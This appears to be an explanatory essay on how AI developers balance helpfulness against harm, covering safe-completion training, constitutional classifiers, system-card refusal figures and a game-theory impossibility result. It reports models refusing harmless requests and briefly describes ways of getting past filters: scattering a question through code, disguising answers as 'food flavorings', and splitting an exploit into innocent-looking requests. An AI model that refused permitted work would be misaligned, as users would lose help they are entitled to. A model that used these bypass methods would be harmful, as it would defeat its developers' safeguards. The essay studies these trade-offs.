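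Reward models trained for harmlessness sometimes judge helpfulness better than those trained for helpfulness, which doesn't fit a simple conflict between the two goals. Some helpfulness tests pair a correct answer with one that looks better but doesn't follow the instructions. On four such tests, the harmlessness models chose the correct answer 64% to 74% of the time, and the helpfulness models 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. But the same harmlessness models were right less than a fifth of the time on two ordinary tests of instruction following. They may simply have given impressive-looking answers low scores, which helps only when those answers are wrong.

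### Why harm may still be separable

In April 2026 another group reported a seemingly conflicting result. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants' ability to produce harmful responses depends on a very small set of parameters, largely separate from those behind general abilities such as mathematics and factual knowledge. The separation was clearer in larger models and in those that had gone through safety training. Disabling those parameters also caused some over-refusal and made the models worse at following instructions, so the separation was not complete.

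Both findings can be true because they concern different tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova studied models that judge answers, and Orgad and colleagues studied models that write them. A network could keep the production of harmful text separate from mathematics and still be unreliable at judging whether a particular question about poisons should be answered. The over-refusal that Orgad and colleagues saw suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in such borderline requests. Their main models were also much larger, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

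Model size may matter a great deal. In one of Tanwar and Atanasova's two model families, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 6 percentage points below the average of the specialised models at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. This fits what Anthropic found in 2022. In the other family, however, the largest model had the widest gap, though its results varied a lot between training runs.

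In the 2022 comparisons, attackers picked the worse answer, and a blank refusal could count as the better one. A reward model that learns those choices accurately will learn to favour evasion, so some of its conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may come from the workers' instructions rather than from the goals themselves. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same models on choices in which people had picked the best reply to a harmful request, then repeat the experiment with much larger models.

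## Judging answers instead of refusing requests

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 two questions. The model refused when the user asked for strategies to make a coworker unhappy. When the user suspected a coworker of planning the same thing and asked which strategies to expect, the model listed several, such as undermining someone in front of others, with examples. The list helps a worried employee prepare, but it is just as useful to a bully who phrases the question that way.

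A model that decides whether to refuse based on the wording of a request will keep making this mistake. Since 2025, developers have put more effort into checking what an answer would enable someone to do, regardless of who asked for it.

### Scoring the answer

OpenAI saw the same weakness in o3, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about remotely igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. o3 supplied a full specification when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same figures.

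OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an alternative called safe-completion, which judges whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into allowed and refused. In the first stage, the assistant learns from examples. To create them, OpenAI attaches its written safety policy to each sensitive request and has a model consult the policy before answering. The model answers fully if the request is harmless, gives only general guidance if the details would be dangerous, and declines with a reason and some alternatives if it can't safely help at all. Another model discards any unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the requests and trains the assistant on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

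The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which reward models give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation of the policy gets an s of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

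reward = h × s

Suppose a full specification for the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A bare refusal and advice about standards and certified equipment both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the advice scores 0.6. The rewards for the three answers are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the advice. Averaging the two scores would have given the dangerous answer 0.5. The rule can still favour a more helpful answer when its safety violation is minor, since an answer scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would beat the advice.

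OpenAI changed its policy on crime to match. Under the old version, the model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new version bases the decision on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe common car-theft methods in broad terms. Intent still matters, because the model must refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

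To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was more realistic but less controlled because those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. Automated graders marked each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

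| Type of request | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so more informative refusals could account for much of the large gain on malicious requests. The gain doesn't mean that the model helped with crimes. The dual-use results are more revealing, because those requests are where refusal training forces a choice between answering and declining. Safe-completion was both safer and more helpful on them, so choosing it over refusal training involved no trade-off. The one exception to the overall pattern was malicious requests about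 crime, on which the matched safe-completion model was slightly less safe.

The graders applied OpenAI's own policy, but human reviewers who had not seen it broadly agreed with them. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, the reviewers rated 90% of the matched safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were also less severe than o3's in a separate test on dangerous biology, where automated graders judged 14.7% of them to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

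Other researchers have tried to improve refusals. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for an open model, based on crisis counselling, that covered subjects such as self-harm and drugs. The instructions raised the quality of the model's refusals by 28.1% without reducing its other abilities. Some of this gain came from the scoring method, which partly rewarded features the instructions had asked for, such as referrals to outside help.

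Safe-completion doesn't help everyone, though. When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the figures and recommended safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. A licensed technician would have got more from o3. The details the technician needs also make the answer dangerous, so no scoring rule can keep the useful details while removing the dangerous ones.

### Filters around the model

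A developer can also leave the assistant as it is and check the messages going in and out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden information. The researchers wrote a list of subjects that were permitted, such as school chemistry, and subjects that were not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated examples of both, which the team used to train one filter for users' messages and another for the assistant's answers.

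The filters reduced the success rate of a set of advanced attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Anthropic had improved security mostly by spending more money, a trade-off that Johansson's triangle allows. An earlier prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks, but it refused far more requests.

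*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways past the filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked innocent on its own. The new filters therefore check each answer together with the question.

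That made filtering take more computation, so the researchers added a lightweight first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that is applied to the assistant's internal activity and takes almost no computation.

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
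|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version beats the previous generation on all three measures. It uses less compute than the version with two filters in sequence and seems harder to break, but it refuses slightly more requests, so the researchers still had to choose among their best designs.

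Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports about 1% more computing and an 87% drop in refusals. The 87% comes from comparing the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points. In the researchers' own side-by-side comparison, refusals fell by only about a third. The security gain is also uncertain because the counts are small. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous generation's rate they would have found about four.

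A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refusals aren't spread evenly across users. Most people never ask about dangerous chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. A chemist could therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

### What the makers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for several recent models on the same two sets of prompts, one harmful and the other harmless but on sensitive subjects. Anthropic ran each model with no system prompt and again with the one from its consumer service. The models below are in order of release.

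| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Harmful answers, consumer service | Over-refusals, consumer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

With the consumer system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers and refused harmless requests less often than Opus 5. It gave harmful answers as often as Fable 5 but refused fewer harmless requests. Without a system prompt, the newest model refused the least and gave the most harmful answers.

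Adding the system prompt moved every model along the trade-off between harmful answers and over-refusals. For Fable 5.1, it cut harmful answers by almost 5 percentage points and raised over-refusals by a third of a point. Whether that is an improvement depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Among 100,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 100 harmful ones, the prompt would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause 340 needless refusals.

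These figures don't measure how often the models cause harm in use. Anthropic graded strictly, and much of Fable 5.1's shortfall came from answers about illegal drugs that discouraged use but included practical detail. It also switched off its production safeguards for these tests, so the figures leave out the attacks that the filters stop and the honest requests they block. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless security work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) used Anthropic's published results to put the loss at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to security.

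An over-refusal rate of 0% may also mean that the test has become too easy, as happened with XSTest. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so readers can't build a longer trend by comparing successive system cards.

Checking one answer at a time also misses harm that an attacker spreads over several answers. Testers hired by Anthropic split attacks on known software flaws into small requests, each defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 answered them, as Anthropic's policy allows. In four sessions the testers produced a working attack, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

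### Safety training that lowers ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training a model to reason had made it less safe, so the researchers added safety training afterwards. Training on direct refusals made two models safer but lowered their reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. A gentler set of safety examples lowered one model's accuracy by less, but also removed less of its harmful behaviour.

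The result applies to that order of training, and later researchers have tried to avoid the loss. One method described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. This could work if harmful behaviour depends on largely separate parameters, as Orgad and colleagues found. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss inevitable, and notes that earlier attempts to remove it still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance from before to after safety training. The tax can be zero under that definition, so researchers need to test each method to see whether the tax is inevitable.

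The cause of such losses is hard to identify. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models authorised security work in a sealed environment. Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 0.7% of the tasks, while a version that outsiders had altered to refuse less completed 14%. Neither version refused anything, and the altered one was also better at ordinary programming. In another model family, the original model did better than the altered one, so refusal training can't be the whole explanation.

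### When everyone can read the advice

Better training could in principle remove all of these losses. Mattsson and colleagues looked for a conflict that would survive even with a perfect AI. They imagined a defender and an attacker playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. An AI that can solve any such game gives advice. A player's best strategy is the one that guarantees the best result against any opponent, and it may involve choosing at random with set odds. Their theorem is that three conditions can't all hold:

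- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to work out her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the AI gives the attacker too little information to work out his.
- No situational awareness: both players receive the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. If the advice lets the defender find her best strategy, the attacker can read the advice and find her strategy too. He can then find his own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations.

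Suppose a guard can watch either a vault holding £2,000 or a till holding £1,000, and a burglar can raid either one. The guard's best strategy is to watch the vault two thirds of the time, which limits the expected loss to about £667 whichever target the burglar picks. Once the burglar knows this, he can work out that raiding the vault one third of the time makes the guard's two options equally costly. Anyone could solve this game on paper, but the theorem is about games too large for either player to solve alone.

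The theorem proves less than the claim that helpful AI must be harmful. The AI can still withhold something from attackers if it gives defenders less than complete help in some games, though the theorem doesn't measure how much less. Public advice also doesn't necessarily leave the defender worse off, since the guard who follows it never expects to lose more than £667. And the conflict comes from the advice only if these games are harder to solve than linear equations, because otherwise the attacker wouldn't need the advice. Computer scientists believe the games are harder but have not proved it.

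### Choosing what to reveal

Mattsson and colleagues get quantities from a second model, in which the players lack information rather than computing ability. In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both search the same place, each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. Half the time the attacker guesses right and they share it, and half the time she keeps it all:

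1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4

If the AI tells both players where the treasure is, both go there and each gets half. Public advice is worth nothing to the defender here, even though private advice would be worth a quarter of the treasure.

Another game, which has a better outcome, has four equally likely situations. In two, the defender's choice alone decides who wins, and in the other two the attacker's choice does. Without advice, the defender again gets 1/2. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins the two they control, so she still gets 1/2. But if it announces only the defender's two situations, she wins both and averages 1/2 in the others, which raises her result to 3/4. The attacker can read the announcements too but gains nothing from them.

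Some current safeguards work similarly. Opus 5's filters let any user search source code for weaknesses but block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic notes is more often a method of attack. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 for an answer that would help only a sincere employee, it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice is of little use to a bully, but it may also be less useful to the employee than the original list.

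Most real conflicts are not zero-sum, and in non-zero-sum games an AI can hurt the person it is trying to help. If it truthfully announces when a defender is strong, to scare off attackers, they will take its silence as a sign of weakness. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the defender's average result from 2 to −3.5.

### Finding out who is asking

The theorem also assumes that the AI knows nothing about who is asking, which is the easiest assumption to change. An assistant could ask the worried employee what the coworker has already said and how it felt. A bully could make up answers, so the questions help only if a convincing lie takes more effort than the advice is worth. A developer could instead make the advice less precise for everyone, but as Mattsson and colleagues point out, a company competing for customers has little reason to.

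Checking people before they get access is more reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited some of their most capable models to approved users, at least at first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

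In the treasure game, this amounts to telling only the defender. Approved researchers get answers that would be too dangerous to give everyone, and Anthropic doesn't have to guess their intentions from each question. But they have to apply and prove who they are, and an attacker who steals an approved account gets the same answers. A hobbyist or student with an honest question but no organisation behind them can only use Fable.
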